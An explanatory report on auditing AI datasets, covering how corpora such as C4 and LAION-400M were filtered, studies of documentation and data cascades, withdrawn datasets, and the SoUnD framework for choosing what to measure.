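# Auditing AI datasets: deciding what to measure, measuring it, and acting on the results

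## What a dataset audit is and where it fits in building a model

A dataset audit is a systematic examination of the data that developers use to train or test an AI system. The auditor starts from stated concerns, such as private information, illegal images or demeaning portrayals of a social group, checks the data against them, and reports to someone who must make or justify a decision. Audits exist because machine-learning systems learn much of their behaviour from examples. An image generator trained on captions full of slurs may learn the slurs, even if nobody intended it.

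The phrase has another meaning in current research. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses it for testing whether a developer trained a model on particular texts. A publisher, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on its journals. The auditor in that case cannot see the training data and infers its contents from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. In this report, the auditor has the dataset and wants to know what it contains.

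### From web page to model

Building a dataset for a language model begins with collecting text. Many developers start from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes regular snapshots of the web. They then filter the snapshots, because much of the content (menus, placeholder text, fragments) is useless for training.

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, shows how much filtering can remove. Raffel and colleagues built it from the April 2019 snapshot and published it in 2020. Their filters dropped lines that did not end in a punctuation mark or had fewer than three words. They also dropped whole pages that had fewer than five sentences, that a language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English, or that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the English text in the snapshot came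 to 1.4 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words in which developers count text, while C4 has 156 billion, from 365 million documents. The filters therefore discarded nearly nine-tenths of the text, and the word list alone removed about a fifth of what had survived all the others. *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues) instead gives C4's size as 356 billion tokens. The lower figure is safer because Dodge and colleagues host the dataset and name the tool they counted with.

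The filtered text then goes into pretraining, where a model learns general patterns by predicting the next token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data for every stage of its model, so its path is unusually easy to follow. The researchers drew a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. The model then went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, followed by a stage of long documents. Fine-tuning used smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets of example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems on which the model is rewarded for good answers. Before release, the model is tested on benchmarks, which are also datasets.

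An audit can take place at any of these points, and its timing determines how developers can respond to the findings. Before pretraining, a developer who finds a problem can drop a source or rewrite a filter and run the pipeline again. After pretraining, the same fix may require training the model again. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, including 47 days for pretraining and the two stages that follow it, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Dodge and colleagues recount that a filtering bug let benchmark questions into the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The developers found the bug only after training had finished, and because retraining cost too much, they estimated its effect on the scores instead.

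Test data needs auditing as well. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the inputs of common language benchmarks and found exact matches for under 2 per cent to over 50 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark. The highest rate came from a benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences, and these matches did not include the answers, so the overlap is less serious than it looks. It still weakens any claim that the material is new to a model.

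None of this can be reconstructed later without records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers log at least the source, collection method and licence of each component, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the version of the dataset used in training. This record of the data's origins, changes and terms of use is called its provenance.

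### Images and captions

LAION-400M is the image counterpart of C4. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in August 2021 as an open substitute for the 400 million image-caption pairs OpenAI had used to train CLIP. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, and OpenAI had released the model but not its training data. LAION's contributors took web pages that Common Crawl had visited between 2014 and 2021 and paired each image with its alt text, the short description provided for readers who cannot see the image. They then scored the pairs with CLIP and removed those below 0.3, a threshold LAION (2021) chose after human evaluations.

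That step relies heavily on one model, CLIP. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that LAION-5B, the much larger successor, started from a pool of 50 billion pairs, of which 5.85 billion were included in the release. Pairs that CLIP scores badly are largely missing from the data, for reasons that may have little to do with caption quality.

LAION published links and captions and left users to download the images themselves. Some links stop working over time, so two teams that audit LAION-400M a year apart may examine somewhat different images. LAION also warned on the release page that the dataset was "non-curated" and unfit for production use. Google nonetheless trained its image generator Imagen partly on it, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still describes the LAION family as the most common open substitute for OpenAI's unreleased data.

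### Audits, datasheets and model tests

People easily confuse auditing a dataset with documenting it. The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators, in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include whether anyone could identify an individual from the data and how much the people who collected it were paid. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, and they oppose automating the process, because they hope that creators who have to write out the answers will reconsider some of their choices.

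Data cards are a later, related format. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at a large technology company to produce 22 of these structured summaries for readers who may have to approve or reject a dataset without being experts in it. Their template covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Datasheets are now part of ordinary professional advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require one before adding a training dataset to their registries.

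Documentation of this kind records what the creators know or believe. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Someone who has assembled a few thousand film reviews can probably say from memory whether any are offensive, but answering the same question for 365 million web pages requires an audit. Dodge and colleagues called their work on C4 documentation, but most of it measured where the pages came from, what the text contained, and what the filters had removed. They found that Google's patent search contributed more text than any other website, and that some of its patents had been machine-translated into English.

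Testing the finished model is different from auditing its data, because it measures what the system does without showing where the behaviour came from. Dodge and colleagues did both. They asked UnifiedQA, a question-answering model descended from one trained on C4, 294,000 questions that each forced a choice between two ethnicities for a flattering or unflattering role. The model tended to choose "Jewish" for the flattering roles and to avoid "Arab". The researchers then counted emotionally loaded words in the C4 paragraphs that mention either group. Of the loaded words near "Jewish", 73.2 per cent were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". This difference is consistent with the model's bias, but they concede that they have not shown that one caused the other. That would require changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the results.

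### Who carries out audits

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reserve the word "audit" for assessments that aim at accountability and are done by people operationally separate from the team that built the system, even if both work for the same company. Díaz and colleagues also include a development team's checks of its own candidate data. The stricter definition has a good rationale, because builders tend to judge their own work leniently, but it would exclude much of the useful activity. Data problems are easiest to fix before training, when often only the developer has the data. An examination should therefore count as an audit if it starts from stated concerns and either informs a decision or holds someone to account. Readers can consider the auditor's independence when they weigh the results.

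Many teams start with an existing dataset, such as C4 or LAION-400M, instead of collecting their own data, and have to decide whether to use all, part or none of it. Because they did not choose the sources and may not know all the filters, their audit is partly an attempt to find out what the dataset's builders decided.

Outside researchers, journalists and advocacy groups have no contract with the dataset's owner and, as Birhane and colleagues note, often struggle to get access. Many therefore study open datasets and draw conclusions about closed ones. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, could report little about Google's internal JFT-300M beyond its approximate size and number of categories, although well-known papers had relied on it. Inferences from open data to closed data are weaker than they often sound, because they hold only to the extent that the closed dataset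 came from similar sources through similar filters. Similarity is a fair assumption among open datasets, since most open text corpora combine C4's filtering rules with those of one other project, according to Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*. Outsiders usually cannot check whether commercial datasets are similar too.

Regulators, unlike other auditors, can impose penalties. In the survey by Birhane and colleagues, government auditors use interviews, tests and document reviews, and some of their audits end in fines. Regulators are also starting to oversee data directly, now that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their data.

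### What labels gave the auditor

In earlier audits, such as that of ImageNet, auditors could begin by reading a list of the dataset's categories, which C4 and LAION-400M do not have. ImageNet sorts its 14 million pictures into some 21,800 categories from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. When ImageNet's own team reviewed the 2,832 categories for people, they marked 1,593 as unsafe, either because the label was offensive in itself or because it could be offensive when applied to a stranger's photograph.

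Labels also give an auditor categories to compare. When every item has a category or a recorded group, an auditor can easily count the items in each, look for groups with few examples, and check whether a model makes more mistakes on some than on others. Díaz and colleagues give this as one reason audits of labelled data became systematic while audits of unlabelled data lagged behind.

Unstructured data is text or images without labels saying what each item contains. C4 does not record who wrote a page, which dialect they used or whom the page is about. Dodge and colleagues observe that people documenting web text often cannot follow standard advice, such as describing its authors. LAION-400M does have captions, but strangers wrote them for their own purposes, without a common scheme. An auditor who wants to know how either dataset portrays women must first decide what counts as a mention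 or a picture of a woman, and then find these with a word list or a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Word lists and classifiers both make mistakes, which affect the audit's results.

Labels are no guarantee of quality, of course. Sometimes they are the worst thing in the dataset.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University published 80 Million Tiny Images in 2008. They had searched for nouns from WordNet on seven image search engines, saved the results at 32 by 32 pixels, and labeled each image with the noun they had searched for. WordNet contains slurs, so some of the labels were slurs. Other researchers had cited the dataset more than 1,700 times by the summer of 2020, when Prabhu and Birhane counted the images under offensive labels. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images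 under the N-word, and labels such as "rape suspect" and "child molester".

The creators took the dataset offline within about a week, apologised, and asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Publicity seems to have helped, since The Next Web (2020) reports that the removal came after a news site, The Register, had contacted the university. The creators withdrew the dataset rather than repair it because it was too large to inspect by hand and its images were so small that people could have trouble recognising what was in them. They could not recall the images that had already spread. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular benchmarks that contain images from the dataset under new labels, stayed in circulation.

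Other datasets have also been withdrawn. MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces, both built from photographs of people who had not consented to this use, were taken down after investigations, and Microsoft discontinued a dataset of "celebrity" faces after the Financial Times examined it. In December 2023, LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M after Stanford researchers reported links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It released a cleaned version of LAION-5B the following August.

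### What to measure, and how

Díaz and colleagues locate part of the difficulty of auditing in "determining what to measure and how to measure it". Tiny Images illustrates the difficulty of deciding what to measure. Anyone with a copy could have read its list of labels in 2008 without any special technique. But researchers used the dataset to build and compare image classifiers for twelve years, and apparently nobody published a check of the labels applied to people.

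C4 illustrates the second half. Its makers chose a reasonable target, offensive language, but measured it by checking pages for words on a list. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter also removed medical and legal pages and discussions of same-sex marriage, and that it removed text in African American English at a much higher rate than text in the English of white Americans. Developers then trained T5 on what remained, and others built UnifiedQA on top of T5. At each step the missing text became harder to notice and harder to restore. Researchers call this compounding of early errors a data cascade. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work less well on writing by and about the people whose pages were removed, though they did not train a model to test this.

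## What practitioners say goes wrong

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "data cascade" for compounding errors, which it found also leave teams with a growing backlog of repairs. The researchers, all at Google, based the paper on remote interviews with 53 people who build AI systems, held between May and July 2020 and lasting about 75 minutes each. Of the 53, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa, mostly Nigeria. Nearly all were applying AI in fields where errors can do serious harm, such as cancer diagnosis, lending, landslide detection and wildlife protection.

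The researchers then coded each transcript for the problems the participant described. By this count, 92 per cent of participants had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3 per cent two or more in a single project.

### Four causes of data cascades

The study identified four causes. The table shows the share of participants who reported each one, and some people reported several.

| Cause | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
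|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness in the physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

Brittleness in the physical world means that a model trained on tidy data fails on the untidy data it receives in use. Some models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when images contained small specks of dust. In a road-safety project, the weather could shift a camera slightly and the system would stop detecting traffic violations. These cascades took the longest to surface, up to two or three years, and almost always surfaced after the system was in use.

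The second cause is that engineers make decisions, such as which records to discard or what counts as a correct label, without the necessary knowledge. One participant's team trained a model on insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims. The participant estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of those decisions were wrong, and nobody could correct them, so the model learned the errors too.

Conflicting rewards arise because the people who collect data often gain nothing from doing it well. A community health worker in India told a startup founder that the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data were good or bad. In an American wildlife project, field staff forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes, and the data were useless for the model. A few participants reported that field workers had invented data. Higher pay did not reliably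 solve the problem, because large payments sometimes led collectors to gather too much of one kind of data.

Poor documentation caused problems when data moved between organisations. A medical robotics team in the United States lost four months of data because collaborators had changed its structure without understanding the context, and the records explaining the data were missing.

The regional differences look striking but come from very small groups. The American figure of 12.5 per cent, for example, represents two people. Some of the gap may arise because American participants mostly used existing sources such as satellite images and public datasets, while most participants in India and Africa had to collect data from scratch through clinics, farmers or patrols.

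### The poaching model and its test score

A team in India built a model to predict where poaching was likely. After deployment, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. When the two groups investigated together, the team learned that its data was missing most poaching attacks. The patrols were already short of resources, so following the predictions could have concentrated them in some areas and left poachers free to operate in others. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report that it happened.

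A conventional test would not have revealed the problem to the team. Developers usually set aside part of a dataset, train the model on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the part it hasn't seen. Both parts come from the same records, so whatever is missing from one is likely to be missing from the other. Suppose poachers strike 100 times in a season and the records include only 30 of the attacks, all near roads. The team trains the model on 20 of them and tests it on the other 10, and it finds nine, a score of 90 per cent. If it does equally well on all the recorded attacks but finds none of the unrecorded ones, it finds 27 of the 100.

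Sambasivan and colleagues call such scores measures of "goodness-of-fit", because they show how well a model fits the data it was given. They also call for measures of "goodness-of-data", which would show how faithfully the data represent what they are supposed to describe and how well they explain it. In the wildlife projects, practitioners realised only afterwards that they should have recorded whether a person was a villager, a wildlife professional or a poacher, whether the land was farm or forest, and where the water sources were. The researchers found no standard metrics of this kind in 2021, and their paper does not supply one.

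An audit of the dataset alone could also have missed the fault. A count of attacks by district would have been accurate for the recorded attacks but would have left out the unrecorded ones. The patrollers could see the problem because they knew the area independently of the data.

The percentages in this study are shares of interviewees who described a problem, not shares of projects or datasets that had one. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and referrals, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. They describe cascades as often avoidable, but they did not compare teams that intervened early with similar teams that did not.

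The study also has limited relevance to web-scale datasets. Only five of the 53 participants worked mainly on language, and 74 per cent had collected data from scratch. C4 was gathered from the web, so its creators did not have to persuade frontline workers such as nurses to record data. Sambasivan and colleagues reasonably believe that similar problems exist throughout AI development, but interviews about high-stakes projects cannot establish this.

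### Models as judges, and crashes that leave no record

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports more recent interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations, including several companies with well-established data operations. The interviews took place between April and June 2026. Nine practitioners worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems, and the rest came from telecoms, industrial automation, data services and general-purpose models. One researcher coded the transcripts. The paper deliberately gives no frequencies, so it can explain how a problem arises but not how common it is.

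Several participants had started using models to judge data because there was too much for people to check. One engineer's team works with lidar scans, which are three-dimensional maps made with laser pulses. If an annotator puts a lane marking in the wrong place on a scan, the automatic checks do not catch it, and the team cannot inspect every scan by hand. Instead, the team trains a first model on its labelled data and runs it over the whole collection to find sequences with an unusually high "loss", where the model's output differs greatly from the human label. The team reworks those labels before the next round of training.

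Using a model to check labels finds many mistakes that people would never get to. But the model learned from the same kind of labels it is checking, so if annotators consistently make the same mistake, the model learns it too and doesn't flag the faulty labels. Correcting statistically for a model judge's errors requires some labels that are independent of the judge. Another participant worried that the problem could go further, with models training on text written by other models and losing any outside source of truth.

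Participants also said that one team owns a data source, another owns a model and a third owns a check, but no one is responsible for the whole chain. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct. One participant in the automotive group called this a "pixel to torque" problem. When a car behaves wrongly, engineers struggle to tell whether the fault lies in the camera image, the training data or the model itself.

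Sambasivan and colleagues blame data cascades mostly on an industry that undervalues data work. But Gopinath and colleagues found errors spreading even in organisations with mature development practices, so taking data seriously does not seem to be enough when each team can see only its own stage.

The clearest example of missing data in the study concerns car crashes. One participant, a product owner, analyses crashes using data recorded by the vehicles. The most severe impacts destroy the recording hardware, so those crashes never enter the dataset. The participant said that a team could study 10,000 crashes and think it understood them, yet be missing the most important tenth, which accounted for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Those figures are one person's estimate, but the mechanism is convincing without them. Collecting more data in the same way will not help, because the most severe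 crashes will still be missing.

The same participant used artificial scenarios to cover rare events. Another pointed out that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones tend to cluster around the originals, so they make the dataset larger without covering unfamiliar cases.

Counts of recorded human trafficking cases can also mislead. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems used against trafficking. One of them, a researcher at an international organisation, warned that a change in the number of recorded cases shows a change in how many people received help, not in how many were exploited. If a charity opened a new shelter, recorded cases could rise while trafficking stayed the same. An auditor therefore needs to know how events get into a dataset before interpreting a count of them.

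People who assemble training data for general-purpose models also face legal uncertainty. A participant in the study by Gopinath and colleagues said that their organisation admits only text with a permissive licence or an explicit contract. Such a rule is of limited use if nobody can reliably tell which data satisfy it. The same participant spoke of "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data" and said that the problem could bring work to a halt.

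### Filling in a datasheet

Good documentation could reveal some of these gaps, since datasheets include questions about how the data were collected and what is missing. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues examined what happens when engineers try to write one. They recruited 15 practitioners from four teams at a large technology company, one of whom withdrew. In the summer of 2020, they interviewed the other 14, asked each to answer 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again.

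The answers in the 11 completed datasheets analysed were mostly thin, and only one datasheet was consistently detailed. Its author spent five or six hours on it, mostly noting where the information already existed. The others took between half an hour and three hours. Many participants left a question blank if they did not know the answer, and only one asked a colleague to confirm something. People who worked with finished datasets often knew little about how an earlier team had collected the data, and trusted that the team had done it properly.

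The content of the answers is more worrying than their length. Participants thought much more about whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset than about whether they should use it or what could go wrong if they did. When the form asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, five people answered some version of "no". Most participants needed prompting before they connected the questions with preventing harm. One explained, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

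Another participant objected to a question about whether the data contained anything offensive or threatening, saying there was no standard tool for answering it. The objection has some merit, since answering the question for a large dataset would require an audit.

As Heger and colleagues say, the exercise was not a fair test of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues, who devised the questions, intended teams to adapt them and answer them at different stages of the work, but the participants received the full list at once, without that guidance. Ten of the 14 also chose datasets that grow continuously, although the questions were designed for fixed ones. The study does show how people at one company responded to a long form that nobody had made mandatory or given them time to complete.

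Documentation can still help the people who read it. Heger and colleagues describe an experiment by Boyd in which data scientists and engineers considered a dataset for a hypothetical project. Those with a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. However, Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, and it was presumably better than those busy engineers produce in an hour.

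In a 2024 study summarised by Gopinath and colleagues, Qian, Reif and Kahng interviewed ten people who prepare data for language models. The interviewees gave data quality a high priority but had no shared definition of it, and they often assessed it by ad hoc inspection. Such a small sample, all from one organisation, is a weak basis for a general claim. But without a shared definition, two reviewers could read the same thousand web pages and reach opposite verdicts on their quality without either making a mistake.

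### What auditors lack

Auditors have many tools, but most serve only a few parts of the job. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, newsrooms and charities. They also catalogued 390 tools that people use or could use in audits. The study covers audits of whole AI systems, so only part of it concerns datasets.

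More than 180 of the tools help auditors identify or manage standards, and 75 of these are statements of principle or similar documents. Roughly 120 analyse a system's performance. Fewer than 50 help auditors discover what harms to look for, and only two help them communicate the results. The researchers found no tool designed for managing or processing the data in an audit. Yet a government auditor said that 90 per cent of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to combine them, and what they could usefully measure.

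The catalogue covers publicly listed tools, found mainly through searches in English up to September 2023. It counts tools without measuring their quality, and one excellent tool may be more useful than fifty checklists. The interviews still suggest that the imbalance is real. A participant from a large technology company said that organisations struggle to know where to begin with an audit. Another, from a civil society group, asked, "What are we auditing for?" Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which only 7 per cent used a standardised framework for their audits overall. Auditors have many statements of principle to draw on, but have not learned from them what to measure.

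Outside auditors also struggle to get data. One said that companies tend to give access to people who are "willing to say nice things" about their technology. Auditors who gather data independently may face retaliation, as in 2021, when Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Some auditors still prefer to work from outside. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access can be a trap, because the company controls what auditors see there, while anyone can study the outputs that affect people's lives. This is a good argument for auditing a recommendation system from outside, but it is less helpful for a closed training dataset, whose contents outsiders can only partly infer from a model's outputs.

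Auditors who have access can still doubt their methods. One auditor at a startup was not convinced that some popular methods for monitoring and checking models were valid. Another participant worried about whether "what we see is what we think it is". Both were concerned that a number may not describe what it is supposed to, which was also the problem with the poaching model's data.

### The difficulties of making a dataset fair

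The people who build datasets have their own account of what causes the problems that auditors find. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people from universities and companies between November 2023 and March 2024. Each had built at least one dataset with fairness as an aim, and participants defined fairness for themselves.

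The resulting taxonomy separates challenges that belong to one phase of the work (setting requirements, design, implementation, evaluation or maintenance) from those that affect every phase. It sorts this second group into five levels: the individual, the discipline, the organisation, regulation, and society and politics.

Difficulties begin at the requirements stage, because a definition of fairness that works in one place may not work in another. One participant observed that race means something different in a South Asian country than in America. In the design phase, dataset builders have to choose categories, and another participant used "Asia" as a single category while acknowledging how varied the region is. Finer categories would have described people better, but they require more data and time.

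During implementation, annotators' backgrounds affect how they label data. A local expert may recognise an architectural style that an outsider would mislabel. But a dataset builder who wants a varied group of annotators may find that the law in some countries forbids asking about the relevant parts of their backgrounds, and companies that supply annotators may refuse to disclose who those annotators are.

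In the evaluation phase, standard quality checks can work against the dataset's purpose. Builders often ask several people to label an item and keep the majority's answer. When labelers judge whether a joke is offensive, this discards the minority's view, which may be the view of the people the joke is about. One participant described how quality filters remove African American vernacular, an effect that Dodge and colleagues measured in C4. Another wanted to test a new, geographically diverse dataset against a fair one, but none existed, so the team was "arguing in circles".

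Datasets also need maintenance because their contents can change without anyone editing them. If the links in a dataset such as LAION-400M fail more often for some groups than for others, the balance of the dataset will gradually shift.

Participants disagreed about whether fairness can be measured. Some offered indicators, such as the demographic mix of the people in the data. One rejected the idea that a person can measure and improve fairness. Another said that even a good measure probably overlooks something. This last view is the most useful for an auditor, who can then measure fairness without treating a good score as proof that the dataset is fair.

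Zhao and colleagues do not say how often each challenge occurs. Their sample leans towards North America and Europe. They first approached creators of public datasets, so their account may fit closed commercial datasets less well. Everyone they interviewed had chosen to work on fairness. Teams that never considered it would probably report fewer difficulties because they had not looked for them.

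### What has changed and what has not

Most of these interviews are several years old, and companies have since hired more people to work on responsible AI, which means finding and reducing the harms AI systems do to people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025, so readers can use it to check which older findings still apply.

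Accounts of improvised documentation are partly out of date. Deng and colleagues cite Heger and colleagues' study as typical of an earlier period, when documentation was patchy and had little connection with fairness or transparency. More recent studies describe designated staff, structured procedures and, in some companies, performance targets that include good documentation. Practitioners are also more aware of the harms AI can cause. The strongest evidence for this is from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 and found that they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Comparisons between surveys of different people are weaker evidence, because the samples may differ in other ways.

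The complaint about rewards has been much more persistent. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from 2019 to 2025, mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other development. A similar number report that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when the work is part of their job. More than 100 describe guidance or tools as too abstract to apply. Deng and colleagues also find that tools focus on model outputs and help much less with earlier stages, such as exploring or labelling a dataset. Responsibility for documentation often remains unclear, as Gopinath and colleagues also heard in 2026.

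These totals show that a complaint is widespread in the research, but not what share of companies it applies to. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people in their workplaces through contextual inquiry and two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. The evidence is therefore strong on what Western practitioners say about their work, but weak on what they do in practice.

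### What a better method can fix

Better techniques would reduce some of these problems even if a team's budget, duties and powers stayed the same. The poaching team could have compared its records with the patrollers' knowledge before training the model. The lidar team could have people label a random sample without seeing the model's judgements, and use those labels to look for mistakes that the model shares with its annotators. Some of the practitioners who spoke to Sambasivan and colleagues monitored incoming camera and sensor data for sudden changes, and a few deliberately added noisy images to the training data so that the model would cope with them.

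Small changes to data collection also helped. One health project in India showed its field partners live indicators of data quality, and the partners became more careful. An aquaculture team with a rare opportunity to collect data in Nordic waters planned its record-keeping in advance. Its notes even included the time of a lunch break, which later helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset.

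A technique helps only if people understand it. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. A larger toolkit would have given them more numbers to choose from, but they needed training, and employers have to provide time for that.

Better technique would not solve some other problems, because practitioners also need the power to act. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe two projects that show this. In one, a team was building a screening tool for workers who might be victims of exploitation. Frontline staff supported collecting photographs to distinguish workers with similar names, but the team decided that the photographs could put workers in danger and was able to leave them out. In the other, a developer working on a tool to assess the risk of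 forced labour at sea concluded that it required long engagement with the people who would use it. The developer's fellowship provided no money, contacts or mandate for that, and the prototype was never finished.

The same applies when annotators notice that their instructions are biased but have few ways to tell anyone, when a company refuses to let auditors in, and when no team owns the chain of data. Software can trace a record from source to model, but a manager still has to make someone responsible for following up on the results.

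Software can fill in parts of a dataset's documentation, such as its size, version and collection dates, and the practitioners in the study by Heger and colleagues wanted it to fill in as much as possible. But it cannot do the thinking that a datasheet's questions about harm are meant to prompt. People need time to answer them, and an employer who rewards them for doing so. Otherwise, they can easily come to treat the datasheet as just another form to complete.

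Better measurement cannot settle disagreements about fairness. It can show that a dataset has few pictures from a region, but not whether the dataset should match the world's population, include the same number of pictures from each region, or favour the places where people will use the system. Someone has to make that choice before the counting starts and have the authority to enforce it.

An analyst could estimate how many crashes are missing from the vehicles' data by comparing it with police or hospital records, which can exist even if the crash destroys the recorder. The comparison uses standard statistics, but getting permission to use the records may be harder.

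## Choosing what to measure

An auditor with a fixed budget can measure only a few of a dataset's properties, such as the share of images that are pornographic. The choice of these properties, called targets, largely determines what the audit can find. A sensible way to choose targets is to start from the decision the audit must inform and work back to the data.

### From a decision to a list of targets

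Suppose a textbook publisher wants to train an image generator for school materials and has to decide how much of a large collection of captioned web images, if any, to use. An auditor who started from the data might accurately report the average image size and the most common caption language, but those figures might not help the publisher decide.

The team begins by listing plausible harms and the people they would affect. Pupils might see sexual images, and the people in those images may never have agreed to their publication. The generator could reproduce a stranger's family photographs in altered form. Girls might notice that it nearly always draws scientists as men. Naming the people affected is useful because many of them are not users, so a list based on user complaints would probably miss those whose photographs are in the data.

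The team then finds out which checks the law requires, since these must be done whatever they cost. Díaz and colleagues treat legal and institutional requirements as the starting point for planning. The law also limits how auditors can work. In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime even for someone trying to remove them, so a team cannot simply download suspicious images to inspect them.

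For each remaining candidate, the team asks what result would change its decision and writes down the answer before measuring anything. The publisher might decide to filter the collection if more than one image in 10,000 is pornographic, and to reject it if filtering cannot bring the rate below that level. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the measurement can wait.

Finally, the team ranks the remaining targets by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the cost of measuring it. Severity and likelihood should carry the most weight, because ranking mainly by cost would favour whatever existing tools already count. Cost can help the team choose between targets of similar importance and decide how thoroughly to measure each one. Pornography would come near the top of the publisher's list because it is harmful to pupils, common on the web and fairly cheap to detect.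 Private photographs of children are also a serious concern, but software cannot easily tell whether a family meant a picture to be public, so the team might examine a few thousand by hand. Stereotyped pictures of scientists are very likely, but they might rank lower because the publisher's editors could catch many of them before printing.

Some organisations score severity and likelihood from one to five and multiply the two. The results look more precise than they are, and a rare catastrophe can get the same score as a frequent nuisance. Colleagues can more easily challenge a short written reason for each target's rank than a score. The whole procedure combines published advice on datasets with ordinary risk assessment, and is supported by reasoning rather than trials.

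### The SoUnD framework

Díaz and colleagues give detailed guidance on listing targets, at least for harms that depend on how people appear in data. Their framework, SoUnD ("social representation in unstructured data"), has three questions: who is in the data, what is in the data, and how the two are associated.

In the "who" analyses, auditors first check whether people are present in the data at all by looking for names, email addresses, faces or voices. They then look for signs of social groups, such as identity terms, dialect, skin tone or the pitch of a voice. Auditors can find some of these signs directly in the data but have to infer others, such as a person's apparent age in a photograph. The same sign can also mean different things in different places. Díaz and colleagues give the example of Hispanic surnames, which are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, so counting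 surnames alone would be a poor way to measure cultural diversity.

The "what" analyses cover content that could be harmful or sensitive regardless of who appears in it, such as offensive language and violent or sexual images. They also cover provenance, including the websites, countries, dates and languages the data came from. Provenance can point to problems that are hard to see in individual items. For example, image classifiers trained mostly on pictures from Western countries are less accurate on pictures from elsewhere.

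The "how" analyses combine the other two, for example by comparing how often different groups appear in sexual images. They are necessary because separate counts can miss a serious problem. A dataset could contain equal numbers of pictures of two groups and a modest share of pornography overall, while nearly all the pornography showed one group.

The 2023 version of the framework describes 30 analyses: eight of people, ten of content and provenance, and twelve of associations. Each has the same planning fields. The analysis object is what the auditor examines, which may be the text itself or a classifier's prediction about it, including any errors. Effort is the estimated time and cost, and dependencies are the word lists or classifiers the auditor will need. The output is the result, and the action is what the team decides to do about it. The table shows how Díaz and colleagues fill in these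 fields for six of the analyses.

| Analysis | Analysis object | Effort | Dependencies | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Text or inferences from it | Medium | Detector for personal information | Share and list of items containing it | Flag for a privacy assessment |
| Dialect | Inferences from text | High | Dialect classifier | Share of text in each dialect | Flag; consider rebalancing |
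| Source countries | Metadata | Low | None | Share of data from each country's web domains | Flag; consider rebalancing |
| Duplicates | Text or images | Low | None | Share of duplicated items | Remove duplicates |
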